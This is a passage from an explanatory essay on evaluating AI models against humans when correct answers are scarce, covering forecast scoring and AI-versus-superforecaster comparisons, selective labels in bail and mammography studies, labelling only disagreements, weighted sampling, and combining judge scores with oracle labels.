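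The evaluator should therefore audit a random sample of the passes as well as the failures. The evaluator can sample failures at a higher rate if errors are more common there, as long as each group is weighted by its actual size when the results are combined. If the key will be used to compare several models, the evaluator should also sample items that all of them pass and items that all of them fail, because comparing the models won't reveal errors in the key for either group.

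Reviewers should not know whether the model passed, and they should work out their own answer before they see the key. Otherwise they will tend to find reasons to excuse a failure or accept a pass without checking it. OpenAI's engineers did part of this on SWE-Bench Pro by forming a judgment from the task, its tests and the reference solution before they looked at the automated analysis. But they reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged. Reviewing a random sample of the 445 others as well would have shown how many broken tasks the filter had missed.

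## Using outcomes that arrive late or only for some cases

For some tasks, later events show which answers were correct, so nobody has to write an answer key. An election produces a winner, and a defendant on bail either returns to court or doesn't. Such outcomes are usually more reliable than a panel's verdict. But they may take months to arrive, and some are known only for the people a judge released or a doctor tested.

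### Scoring forecasts

Forecasters usually give probabilities, and marking each forecast simply right or wrong would treat 51% and 99% alike. Evaluators therefore use the Brier score, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, defines as

Brier score = average of (p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

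Suppose a forecaster gives three events chances of 80%, 30% and 60%, and only the first event happens. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, which average 0.163. A bolder forecaster who said 100%, 0% and 100% would have squared errors of 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.333. Both forecasters favored the correct outcome for two of the three events, but the bolder one has a worse average because the confident mistake on the third event produced a larger error.

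Forecasters also have no reason to exaggerate. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if he says so. His expected score would worsen to 0.30 if he said 100% and to 0.25 if he said 50%.

Brier scores, where lower is better, depend on the questions as well as on skill. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 even if 70% is exactly right, and one who correctly forecasts 50% for coin flips scores 0.25. A model that forecasts 10% for events that happen 5% of the time scores 0.05 on average, although its forecasts are twice as high as they should be. A fair comparison of humans and models therefore needs the same questions for both.

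A fair comparison also needs forecasts made at the same time. If a person forecasts in May whether a bill will pass, and a model answers in June after a committee has approved it, the model has the advantage of an extra month of news. Old questions are a bigger problem, because the outcome may be in the model's training data. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that avoids this by using only questions that are still open when the forecasts are submitted.

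Evaluators then have to wait until a whole batch of questions has closed before scoring it. Take 100 questions of the form "Will this happen by 31 December?", each with a 20% chance. By June, perhaps 10 of the events have happened. Only those 10 questions have answers, all of them yes, because no question can resolve to no before the deadline. On these 10, a forecaster who correctly said 20% gets a Brier score of 0.64, and one who said 90% gets 0.01, where lower is better. In January, when all 100 questions have answers, their expected scores are 0.16 and 0.65.

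### Models against the best human forecasters

In 2024, the best human forecasters were clearly ahead of the best models. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists ForecastBench scores from that year, where lower is better: 0.096 for superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments), 0.121 for the general public, and 0.136 for the best model. With access to a crowd's forecasts, the best model reached 0.122. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) still placed superforecasters ahead of every model.

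The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that by July 2026 it could no longer distinguish the top AI systems from superforecasters in accuracy. A test of the hypothesis that the top system, from the company Cassi AI, is exactly as accurate as superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so a gap as large as the observed one would often arise by chance. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. High p-values don't establish that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters, because too few questions would also produce high p-values.

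The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the models have since answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. *The copier line*, an outside analysis of the benchmark's code, explains the adjustment for questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. The difficulty of a question is the squared error of its market price on the day the forecast was due. The superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173, which means they did slightly better than the market. Their 57 resolved market questions count as much in the overall score as their 521 questions about data series such as share prices.

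This adjustment assumes that beating the market is as hard in 2026 as it was in 2024. If traders now use AI and prices have become more accurate, the same margin over the market takes more skill, and the comparison would understate the models' skill. If the newer markets attract traders who are less careful, it would overstate it. Only new human forecasts can settle this, and the institute planned to collect some in autumn 2026.

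Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, raised a further objection in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. New AI systems enter every two weeks, and with enough entries, one will pass the human mark by luck. The statistical point is sound, though the company has an interest in the result. In the models' favor, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 announcement pointed out that the human score is the median forecast of a crowd, which is usually better than any one member's. A single model that equals the median has therefore probably overtaken most individual superforecasters.

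Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has had people and models forecast the same questions at the same time. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in four successive quarters, by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points on the platform's head-to-head scale. The 8.9-point lead could have been due to chance, but the 20-point lead, in the second quarter of 2025, had a 95% interval of 11.4 to 28.6. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that the professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

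In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, describes such wins as closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head tests. The cup had hundreds of entrants, and in a field that large, luck partly determines who finishes at the top. The top AI systems are probably now close to the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but the evidence that they are better is weak.

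Smaller comparisons can look more decisive. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked people and models to judge 30 technology projects on Kickstarter while fundraising was still open. The correlation between rankings and results was between 0.04 and 0.45 for the people and 0.74 for the best model. With 30 projects, an observed correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.87. Some of the best model's lead is also due to luck, because it was selected as the best of several.

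### Market prices as a stand-in

Before the outcomes arrive, an evaluator can score forecasts against a market price or the median forecast of a crowd. Like scoring classifiers against human labels, this can penalize a model for being more accurate than the reference. Suppose the market gives each event in a series a 60% chance, and 80% of them will happen. A model that forecasts 80% for each event has a squared distance of 0.04 from the price, while a model that copies the price has a distance of zero. Once the events have resolved, the first model has the better average Brier score, 0.16 compared with 0.20.

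Prices are more useful as a baseline for forecasts than as a substitute for the outcome. The evaluator records the price when the forecast is made, waits for the outcome, and compares the errors of the forecast and the price. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) did this with seven models on the 104 matches of a football tournament. The score is the sum of the squared errors across a match's three possible results, so assigning each result equal probability would score 0.667. The best model scored 0.497 with forecasts made two hours before kick-off, and the bookmakers' closing odds scored 0.498.

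A difference of 0.001 over 104 matches could easily be due to chance, and even a real advantage takes many questions to detect. Suppose the true chance is 70% on every yes/no question, and the model says 70% while the market says 60%. The model gains 0.07 on the market when the event happens and loses 0.13 when it doesn't, so its average advantage is 0.01. The evaluator would need roughly 340 independent questions before the average advantage was twice its standard error, the usual measure of how far chance moves an average.

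Averaging several models is a poor replacement for a crowd when the models make similar forecasts. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, the combined forecast improved on the average model by only 0.0047, because the seven models rarely disagreed by much. Checking whether a forecaster's answers contradict each other can also reveal errors before any outcome arrives.

Some questions may never get an answer, however long we wait. For example, "If the Democrats win the next election, will the stock market crash?" can be answered only if the Democrats win. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts consulted for that essay thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions and expected gradual improvement.

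### When a decision hides the outcome

A judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial must predict what the defendant would do if released. We can check this prediction only for the defendants the judge releases.

Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of them reoffend. A model would also release 700, but not the same 700.

| Group | People | Reoffenders if released |
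|---|---|---|
| Both would release | 600 | 90 |
| Only the judge would release | 100 | 50 |
| Only the model would release | 100 | Unknown |
| Neither would release | 200 | Unknown |

Of the people the model would release, 90 are known to have reoffended. The judge jailed 100 of the others, and anywhere from none to all of them might have reoffended if released. The model's total is therefore between 90 and 190, or 12.9% to 27.1% of its releases, compared with 20% for the judge. The model is better if fewer than 50 of those 100 people would have reoffended, but the data don't show whether that is true.

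Assuming that these defendants would have reoffended at the same 15% rate as the 600 may underestimate the model's failures. Under that assumption, the model has 105 failures and clearly beats the judge. But the judge met the defendants, while the model had only their files. The judge may have jailed them because of something missing from the files, such as a threat made in court. If so, they were more dangerous than released people with similar records.

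In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju and colleagues found a way to recover many of the missing outcomes without guessing them. Some judges in a court are much more lenient than others and release people whom their stricter colleagues would have jailed, which shows what such people do when released.

Suppose a second, more lenient judge in the same court also hears 1,000 cases and releases 900 people, of whom 200 reoffend. The model would again release 700 people. The lenient judge released 660 of those 700, of whom 95 reoffended, and jailed the other 40. Between 95 and 135 of the model's 700 would therefore reoffend, a much narrower range than before and entirely below the strict judge's 140.

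The method of Lakkaraju and colleagues, which they call contraction, removes the remaining gap by letting the model choose only among people whose outcomes are known:

1. Take the 900 people whom the lenient judge released.
2. Rank them by the model's estimate of their risk.
3. Jail the 200 with the highest risk, which leaves 700 releases, as many as the strict judge made.
4. Count the reoffenders among those 700 and compare the number with the strict judge's.

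If the 200 riskiest people include 95 reoffenders, 105 reoffenders remain, compared with 140 for the strict judge. This count uses only real outcomes, but it reflects the lenient judge's decisions as well as the model's, since she had already jailed 100 people before the model chose. If she jailed them for good reasons that the files didn't show, the model's result benefits from her judgment. This problem is small when the lenient judge releases nearly everyone, but a court may not have such a judge.

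The result depends on both judges seeing the same kinds of defendants, which random assignment of cases would ensure. If the lenient judge sits on quiet weekday mornings and gets milder cases, her released defendants will reoffend less for that reason alone, and we would wrongly credit the model with the difference. In this example, a difference of 35 reoffenders per 1,000 cases between the two judges' caseloads would erase the model's whole advantage.

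*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) states the assumption in terms of causal inference. Random assignment makes the judge an instrumental variable, which affects whether a person goes free but has no other connection to how dangerous that person is. In the example, the strict judge's records imply that between 14% and 44% of defendants would reoffend if the court released everyone, depending on how the 300 jailed people would have behaved. The lenient judge's records imply between 20% and 30%. If both judges drew from the same population, the narrower range applies to the strict judge's defendants too.

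Comparing lenient and strict judges doesn't help with defendants whom every judge jails. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes adding these consistent decisions to the data as if they were outcomes. This is reasonable if the judges agree because they know something relevant, but if they share a prejudice, the added labels repeat it and the evaluation again measures agreement with the judges.

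Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied this reasoning to actual bail decisions, using courts' nearly random assignment of cases to judges. In one simulated policy, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. They also considered whether judges had been pursuing other aims, such as preventing violent crime or avoiding racial inequity. Violent crime also fell in the simulations, and the algorithm could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities.

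These effects are large, and the comparison is far better than one that ignores the jailed defendants. But the effects are estimates of what would have happened if courts had followed the algorithm exactly, which no court did. The outcomes also come from official records, so a released defendant who commits an undetected crime counts as a success for whoever would have released him.

A randomised trial can test what happens when judges receive advice from a real tool. Ben-Michael and Greiner (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial that randomised whether the judge saw a risk assessment's recommendation. Random assignment solves part of the missing-outcome problem, because both groups of cases should contain about the same number of people who would reoffend if released. If judges with the tool release 10 fewer such people, they must have detained about 10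 more of them, even though nobody can observe what the detained people would have done.

Suppose each group has 1,000 cases. Judges without the tool release 700 people, of whom 140 reoffend and 560 don't. Judges with it release 720, of whom 130 reoffend and 590 don't. The tool prevented 10 mistaken releases and 30 mistaken detentions, so the share of correct decisions rises by four percentage points. The evaluator can calculate this improvement without knowing either group's accuracy.

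In the actual trial, the recommendations did not improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions to impose cash bail. Ben-Michael and Greiner also estimated that replacing the judge with either the risk score or a large language model would make the decisions worse. These findings show that the result Kleinberg and colleagues got in simulations doesn't carry over to every tool a court might buy. They don't contradict that result, because the simulations tested a different algorithm on a different decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), reviewing the wider evidence in *Man and Machine*, conclude that AI advice has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

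### When a test hides the outcome

Breast cancer screening has a similar gap. Radiologists read a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and call a woman back for further tests only if it looks suspicious. A biopsy can then confirm or rule out cancer. Women whose mammograms look normal don't get a biopsy, so if the radiologists miss a cancer, the records show a healthy breast.

Suppose 70 of 10,000 women have cancer, and radiologists find 50 of them. A model flags 45 of those 50, along with 12 of the 20 the radiologists missed. Its sensitivity, the share of cancers it finds, is 57 out of 70, or 81%, compared with 71% for the radiologists. But the biopsy records contain only the 50 cancers the radiologists found. The radiologists' sensitivity according to those records is 100% and the model's is 90%, and the 12 cancers only the model found count as false alarms.

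Follow-up corrects much of this. Some of the missed tumours grow until the woman notices a lump or a doctor finds the cancer for another reason. Doctors call these interval cancers because they are found between screenings, or within two years of a woman's last screening. If 15 of the 20 missed cancers appear this way, and the model had flagged 9 of them, its measured sensitivity is 54 out of 65, or 83%, against 77% for the radiologists. The ranking is now right, but both figures are still too high because five cancers remain hidden.

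Follow-up data can change the assessment of a new version of a model. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of one program on Norwegian screening data. The older version gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%. Without follow-up data, an evaluator would have reported a clear improvement and not known that, by this measure, the newer version was no better at finding the cancers that radiologists had missed.

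However, an interval cancer isn't always the result of a reading error. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 (31.1%) and nothing abnormal in the other 82. Some of those 82 women's tumours may have been invisible on the image, and others may have started later. As with the chest X-rays, the evaluator has to decide whether an answer should be judged against what was in the patient's body or what was visible in the image.

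Researchers can also test more of the women who would otherwise go unchecked. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which an AI read mammograms alongside two radiologists who did not see its results. A high AI score sent the mammogram to a joint review even if both radiologists had judged it normal. In *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, researchers randomly assigned women with normal readings but AI scores in the top 6.9% to an MRI scan or no scan. Neither design reveals cancers in women with normal readings and low AI scores.

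The MASAI trial in Sweden compared whole screening systems instead, and its final results appeared in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). The trial included 105,934 women, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), and the researchers randomly assigned them to two groups of equal size. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked findings for the radiologists to consider.

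The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the standard group had 1.76, or about 82 women against 93. This difference could easily be due to chance. The trial met its main aim, which was to show that the AI system was not worse by more than a set margin. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that the AI group's radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, and that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group.

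Sensitivity here is the share of cancers found at screening, out of those found at screening plus the interval cancers. For standard reading, this is 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76), or about 74%. For AI-supported reading, it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. The medical reference service epocrates reports a p-value of 0.031 for the difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening clears, was 98.5% in both groups.

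About two-thirds of the gain in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78.4%. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, but 7.95 per 1,000 were found in the AI group and 6.76 in the standard group. Unless the difference is due to chance, standard reading probably missed slow-growing tumours that were still undetected two years later. If the standard group also had 7.95 cancers per 1,000, its radiologists found only 63% of them at screening.

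Some of those slow tumours might never have harmed anyone, and finding them would lead to needless treatment. The position paper takes the opposite view, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Stronger evidence of a benefit comes from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, which reports that women in the AI group were less likely to be diagnosed with aggressive or advanced cancer in the two years after screening. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial did not test whether the software alone would be more accurate than a radiologist.

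## Deciding which items to spend oracle labels on

An evaluator can get the correct answer from a biopsy, a laboratory test or a specialist without waiting for events to reveal it. But these are expensive, and a budget may cover only a few hundred items, so how much the evaluator learns depends heavily on which items they choose.

### Label only the disagreements

To find out whether a human or a model is more accurate, an evaluator can skip the items on which they gave the same answer. On those items, both are right or both are wrong, so an oracle label wouldn't change the difference between their accuracies.

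To derive this, let d be 1 on an item that only the model got right, −1 on an item that only the human got right, and 0 on all others. The difference between their accuracies is the average of d over all items, so

difference = (items only the model got right − items only the human got right) / all items.

When both gave the same answer, d is 0 whatever the oracle label is, so the two counts in the formula come only from items where the answers differ.

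Suppose a human and a model answer 1,000 items and disagree on 120. The oracle label matches the model's answer on 70 of these, the human's on 35, and neither on 15, which can happen when there are more than two possible answers. The model's accuracy on the 1,000 items is then exactly (70 − 35) / 1,000, or 3.5 percentage points, higher than the human's.

To predict how the two would compare on other items of the same kind, the evaluator needs a confidence interval. The variance of d is 105/1,000 − 0.035² = 0.1038, so the standard error is √(0.1038 / 1,000) = 0.0102. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side, or about ±2 points. If the evaluator had used the 120 labels on random items instead, the standard error would have been √(0.1038 / 120) = 0.0294 and the interval ±5.8 points. That is too wide to tell which of the two is better, because about 106 of the 120 labels would have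 gone to items on which they agreed.

| Items labelled | Oracle labels | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Random items | 120 | ± 5.8 points |
| A random half of the disagreements | 60 | ± 2.8 points |
| All disagreements | 120 | ± 2.0 points |
| All items | 1,000 | ± 2.0 points |

The same arithmetic helps to plan a study. Let m be the number of disagreements on which exactly one of the two is right, and w the share of those that the model wins. The difference is then about (2w − 1) × √m standard errors away from zero. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the evaluator should aim for 2.8 standard errors, which requires

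m = 7.8 / (2w − 1)².

If the model wins two-thirds of these disagreements, about 70 are enough. If it wins 55%, the evaluator needs about 780. At the rates in the example, getting 780 would take about 900 oracle labels, but the human would first have to answer about 7,400 items to produce enough disagreements. When the human and the model are closely matched, the human's answers may cost more than the oracle's.

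### What the agreed items would have shown

Labelling only the items on which two sources disagree does not measure how accurate either source is. *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE* compared two models on 321 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The models gave the same answer to 257 questions, and 13 of those shared answers were wrong. Assuming that every shared answer was correct would have overstated both models' accuracy by four points but left the difference between them unchanged.

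The remedy is to also label a random sample of the agreed items. In the example, the human and the model agree on 880 items. If the evaluator labels 100 of these and finds 90 correct, about 792 of the 880 are probably correct. The model's accuracy is then (792 + 70) / 1,000, or 86.2%, and the human's is 82.7%. Each figure is uncertain by about five points. But an error in the estimate of 792 changes both accuracies by the same amount, so the difference is still 3.5 points and keeps its narrower interval.

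In *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023) compared an old and a new version of a neural network that screens recordings from implanted heart monitors made by their employer, Medtronic. The network looks for false alarms about atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The two versions disagreed on 307 of 4,302 recordings, and experts labelled only those, which saved 93% of the labelling work. To get absolute figures, the researchers relied on assumptions instead of a sample. They assumed that 61.5% of the recordings showed real atrial fibrillation and that the old version still had the specificity of 72.7% measured in an earlier study. Adding the improvement calculated from the disagreements to that figure gave the new version a specificity of 87.5%.

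As a check, experts labelled every item in a separate set of 1,372 recordings. The new version's specificity there was 88.9%, close to the shortcut's estimate. The old version's was 81.4%, however, rather than the 72.7% assumed in the shortcut, so the improvement was 7.5 points, about half the 14.8 that the shortcut had implied. The two sets may have contained different kinds of recordings. But if the old version's specificity had also been 81.4% on the first set, the same calculation would have put the new version at about 96%. Any error in the assumed baseline produces an equal error in the result, and labelling a sample of the agreed recordings would have revealed it.

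Items that two classifiers label the same way can still affect their ranking if the score is something other than accuracy. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten items, four of which are truly positive. The classifiers disagree on three items, only one of which is positive. The first calls all three positive and the second calls all three negative. Of the other seven items, both classifiers call three positive and four negative. The second classifier gets one more item right than the first, whatever the true labels of those seven are. But if the other three positives are among the four items both called negative, the first classifier has the higher F1 score, 0.2 against 0. If they are the three items both called positive, the second has the higher score, 0.86 against 0.8.

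Fernández-Barrios and colleagues checked how often this matters with 3,200 pairs of classifiers on tasks such as predicting diabetes and detecting malware. In about a fifth of the comparisons in their main test, labels on the items where the two classifiers disagreed did not settle which one was ahead by at least 0.01 in F1. Pairs disagreed on an average of 54.5 items out of 500, and 20 more labels on well-chosen items where they agreed were enough to pick a classifier within 0.01 of the better one. Finding the exact winner took 121 labels in all.

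Scores that depend on confidence need many more labels than accuracy does. A classifier might answer only the items it is most confident about and leave the rest to a person, in which case a confident mistake does more harm than a hesitant one. Two classifiers can give identical answers and still differ on such a score, because one was more confident on the items they both got wrong. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, made 108 comparisons on nine data sets. Labeling the items on which the classifiers disagreed settled every choice based on accuracy, but none based on a confidence-dependent score. Settling the latter took 56% to 57% of all the labels on average, even for someone who knew in advance which items to label. Comparing Brier scores also takes many labels, since two forecasters rarely give exactly the same probability.

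When there are many models, they will all agree on few items, so the evaluator also has to choose which disagreements to label. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) presents a method called Model Selector for making this choice. On one set of photographs, it needed 65% fewer labels than the best competing method to find a model within five points of the most accurate one. The reduction was only 9% for a model within three points and 17% for one within two.

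### Sampling hard items more often

Estimating absolute accuracy requires labels from every kind of item, but the rates need not be equal. An evaluator can label a larger share of the hard items, where mistakes are more common, but the estimate will be badly misleading unless the evaluator corrects for the oversampling.

Suppose a model is unsure about 200 of 1,000 items. It gets 60% of those right and 95% of the other 800, for an overall accuracy of 88%. A human gets 85% right in both groups. If the evaluator labels 100 items from each group, the model gets 60 + 95 = 155 of the 200 right, or 77.5%, while the human gets 85%. The human appears to be well ahead, although the model is more accurate overall. This happens because the sample contains too many items that are hard for the model but not for the human.

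To correct for this, the evaluator weights each label by one divided by the probability of choosing that item. Hard items had a one-in-two chance of being labelled and easy items had a one-in-eight chance, so a label on a hard item counts twice and a label on an easy item counts eight times. The model's estimated accuracy is then (60 × 2 + 95 × 8) / 1,000, or 88%.

Weighted sampling also makes the estimate somewhat more precise. With 200 labels on random items, the interval for the model's accuracy would be about plus or minus 4.5 points. With labels on 100 hard items and 100 easy ones, it would be 3.9. But with 180 hard items and 20 easy ones, the interval would widen to 7.8 points, because each easy label would stand for 40 items.

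Weighting can't correct for items that had no chance of being selected for labelling. The exception is when an evaluator compares the accuracy of two humans or models and labels only the items on which they disagree, because the items on which they agree contribute exactly zero to the difference, whatever the oracle's labels would be.

### Choosing items with the help of a judge

A judge, meaning a model or cheap rater whose verdicts stand in for oracle labels, can score every item, and the evaluator can use a smaller number of weighted oracle labels to correct the judge's average. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how many items to send to the oracle, and which ones. If every item has the same chance p of going to the oracle, the best value is

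p = √( (cost of judge / cost of oracle) × E / (V − E) ),

where V is the variance of the oracle's scores, and E is the average squared difference between the judge's score and the oracle's. If E is nearly as large as V, or larger, the best policy is to ask the oracle about every item.

For a model that is right 80% of the time, V is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the judge marks 10% of the model's answers wrongly, E is 0.10, and if each verdict costs a hundredth as much as an oracle label, the formula gives p = √(0.01 × 0.10 / 0.06), or about 13%. With a budget of 200 oracle labels, the evaluator can have the judge score about 1,440 items and the oracle check 186 of them. The result is as precise as 276 oracle labels alone. If the judge were wrong on only 5% of answers, the same budget would give the precision of 485 oracle labels. A judge with 84% accuracy adds nothing here, because its E of 0.16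 equals V.

The evaluator can do better by sending an item to the oracle with higher probability when the judge is more likely to be wrong about it. The best probability is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that item, up to 1. If the judge is wrong on 4% of easy items and 36% of hard ones, hard items should go to the oracle three times as often, even though the judge is wrong about them nine times as often.

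Angelopoulos and colleagues tested both rules on 1,073 comparisons between answers from GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. They wanted to estimate how often GPT-4's answer was better, with a typical error of five percentage points. The rule that chose items by expected error needed about 40% of the budget needed to label everything. On a subset of only the comparisons that were easiest and hardest for the judge, it needed about 50%.

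However, the "oracle" in this test was a larger language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, with ten votes on each comparison, and the judge was a smaller model trained to predict the larger model's verdicts. The savings may be smaller with human experts, because the judge would probably predict their verdicts less well. On a question-answering task with human labels, both rules still beat labelling everything, but choosing items by expected error was only slightly better than choosing them at random, because the judge's estimates of its own uncertainty were poor. A version of the rule given the judge's true errors often did far better.

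Poor uncertainty estimates can also do harm. If the judge is confidently wrong about an item, the rule will rarely select it, and when it does, that label gets a very large weight. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, fit a smooth curve that converts uncertainty into a labelling probability, so that a few bad estimates have less influence. The curve can be less steep than the square-root rule or have a different shape, depending on the data and what the evaluator wants to estimate.

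They tested the method on 19,596 labelled chest X-rays, comparing the odds of an enlarged heart in patients under 40 and over 40. They hid the labels, then revealed them only for the 10% to 20% of images that each method selected. Only about a fifth of the patients were under 40, so a random sample would contain few of them. The new method's estimate was as precise as one from a random sample with nearly three times as many labels and no predictions. Part of this gain came from the predictions, since adding them also improved the estimate from random sampling, and the rest came from choosing the images better.

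### One label each, or several?

So far, we have assumed that every label is correct. If the available experts make mistakes, the evaluator can ask several of them about each item and take a majority vote, but then the budget covers fewer items.

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that the best way to find the better of two classifiers on a yes/no task is to collect one label each for as many items as possible. Suppose the classifiers are 85% and 80% accurate, the experts are right 80% of the time, all errors are independent, and the budget is 1,500 labels. The better classifier scores higher about 98% of the time with one label on each of 1,500 items, compared with about 95% of the time with three labels on each of 500 items.

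Voting doesn't improve the labels enough to make up for the smaller sample. Labels with accuracy r shrink the expected gap between the classifiers to 2r − 1 times its true size, as the formula in the first section implies. A five-point gap becomes three points with single labels and about four with a majority vote of three. However unreliable the experts are, three votes increase the expected gap by at most a factor of 1.5 over single labels, but labeling a third as many items makes the random error √3, or about 1.73, times as large.

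The proof holds for sufficiently large budgets. Dorner and Hardt also checked nearly five billion combinations of accuracies and sample sizes, including very small samples, and found no convincing exception under the theorem's conditions. Those conditions are that experts are right more often than chance, that their mistakes don't favour the worse classifier, and that voting doesn't improve the labels mainly on items that the better classifier gets right.

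A model that has learned the annotators' mistakes can break the condition about favouring the worse classifier. Suppose the better classifier alone is right on 10% of items, and the worse one alone on 6%. The labels are right on 65% of the first group and 85% of the second, because the worse classifier shares many of the experts' misconceptions. The better classifier's expected lead is then 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 6, or −1.2 points. Labelling more items would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong winner. Taking the majority of eleven independent labels per item raises the expected lead to about one point, because individual experts are still right more often than not.

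The theorem also assumes that adding new items takes little effort. That is often true when comparing two models, but when a human is being compared, they have to answer each new item before anyone knows whether it is a disagreement. In the example with 120 disagreements in 1,000 items, each further disagreement requires about eight more human answers. Once every existing disagreement has one label, getting a second label for some of them may improve the comparison with less effort than finding new disagreements.

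An earlier experiment with human evaluators fits the theorem. *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (2021) compared ways of assigning workers to judge which of two systems produced the better output. Assigning one worker per item required the least labelling to reach a decision, whether the difference between the systems was large or small. When the researchers repeated one comparison at a different time, though, assigning one worker per item took about the same effort to reach 99% confidence as assigning up to three.

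Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reached the opposite conclusion for a different kind of task. They assumed that questions such as how toxic a comment is have no single right answer, and that a model should match the range of ratings people give. They simulated ratings resembling real data sets, along with one nearly ideal model and one slightly worse. When they scored the models by how far their average ratings were from the human averages, the difference between the two models was easier to detect with fewer items and more ratings per item, in some cases as many as 100. Even with 1,000 items, detecting it took at least 25 ratings per item.

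An average of five ratings is a noisy target. If the true average for a comment is 2.0 but five raters average 2.4, a model that predicts 2.3 will look better than one that predicts 2.0. Collecting more ratings per item reduces this error. However, the simulation also gave each model as many responses per item as there were human ratings, so some of the improvement may come from running the models more often, which is much cheaper than hiring raters. When Homan and colleagues instead scored each model by the number of items on which it came closer to the human average, more items with fewer ratings each worked better, as in Dorner and Hardt's theorem.

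An evaluator should therefore usually buy one label per item to find out which of two sources is more often right, but many ratings per item to find out how closely a model matches the spread of people's opinions. Measuring how much more accurate one source is also requires some repeated labels, which help estimate the experts' own accuracy. For example, if a model and another source disagree on 105 items in a 1,000-item yes/no test, and the model is right on 70 of them, its true lead is 3.5 points. Experts who are right 80% of the time would be expected to favor the model on only 63 of those items and the other source on 42, which shrinks the apparent lead to 2.1 points. Dividing by 2r − 1, where r is the experts' accuracy, corrects this. Here the divisor is 0.6, which gives 3.5 points again.

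## Combining a few oracle labels with many cheap judgments

A judge can mark 10,000 answers for less than an expert would charge for a few hundred. But the share of answers the judge passes can be far from the share that are right, so the evaluator needs to correct the judge's average using the oracle's labels on a chosen subset of items.

### Why a judge's scores mislead

Judge bias is the average score a judge gives minus the average score the oracle would give. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, write it in terms of three quantities. Let b be the model's accuracy, p the share of its right answers that the judge passes, and q the share of its wrong answers that the judge rejects. Then

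judge bias = (1 − q) × (1 − b) − (1 − p) × b.

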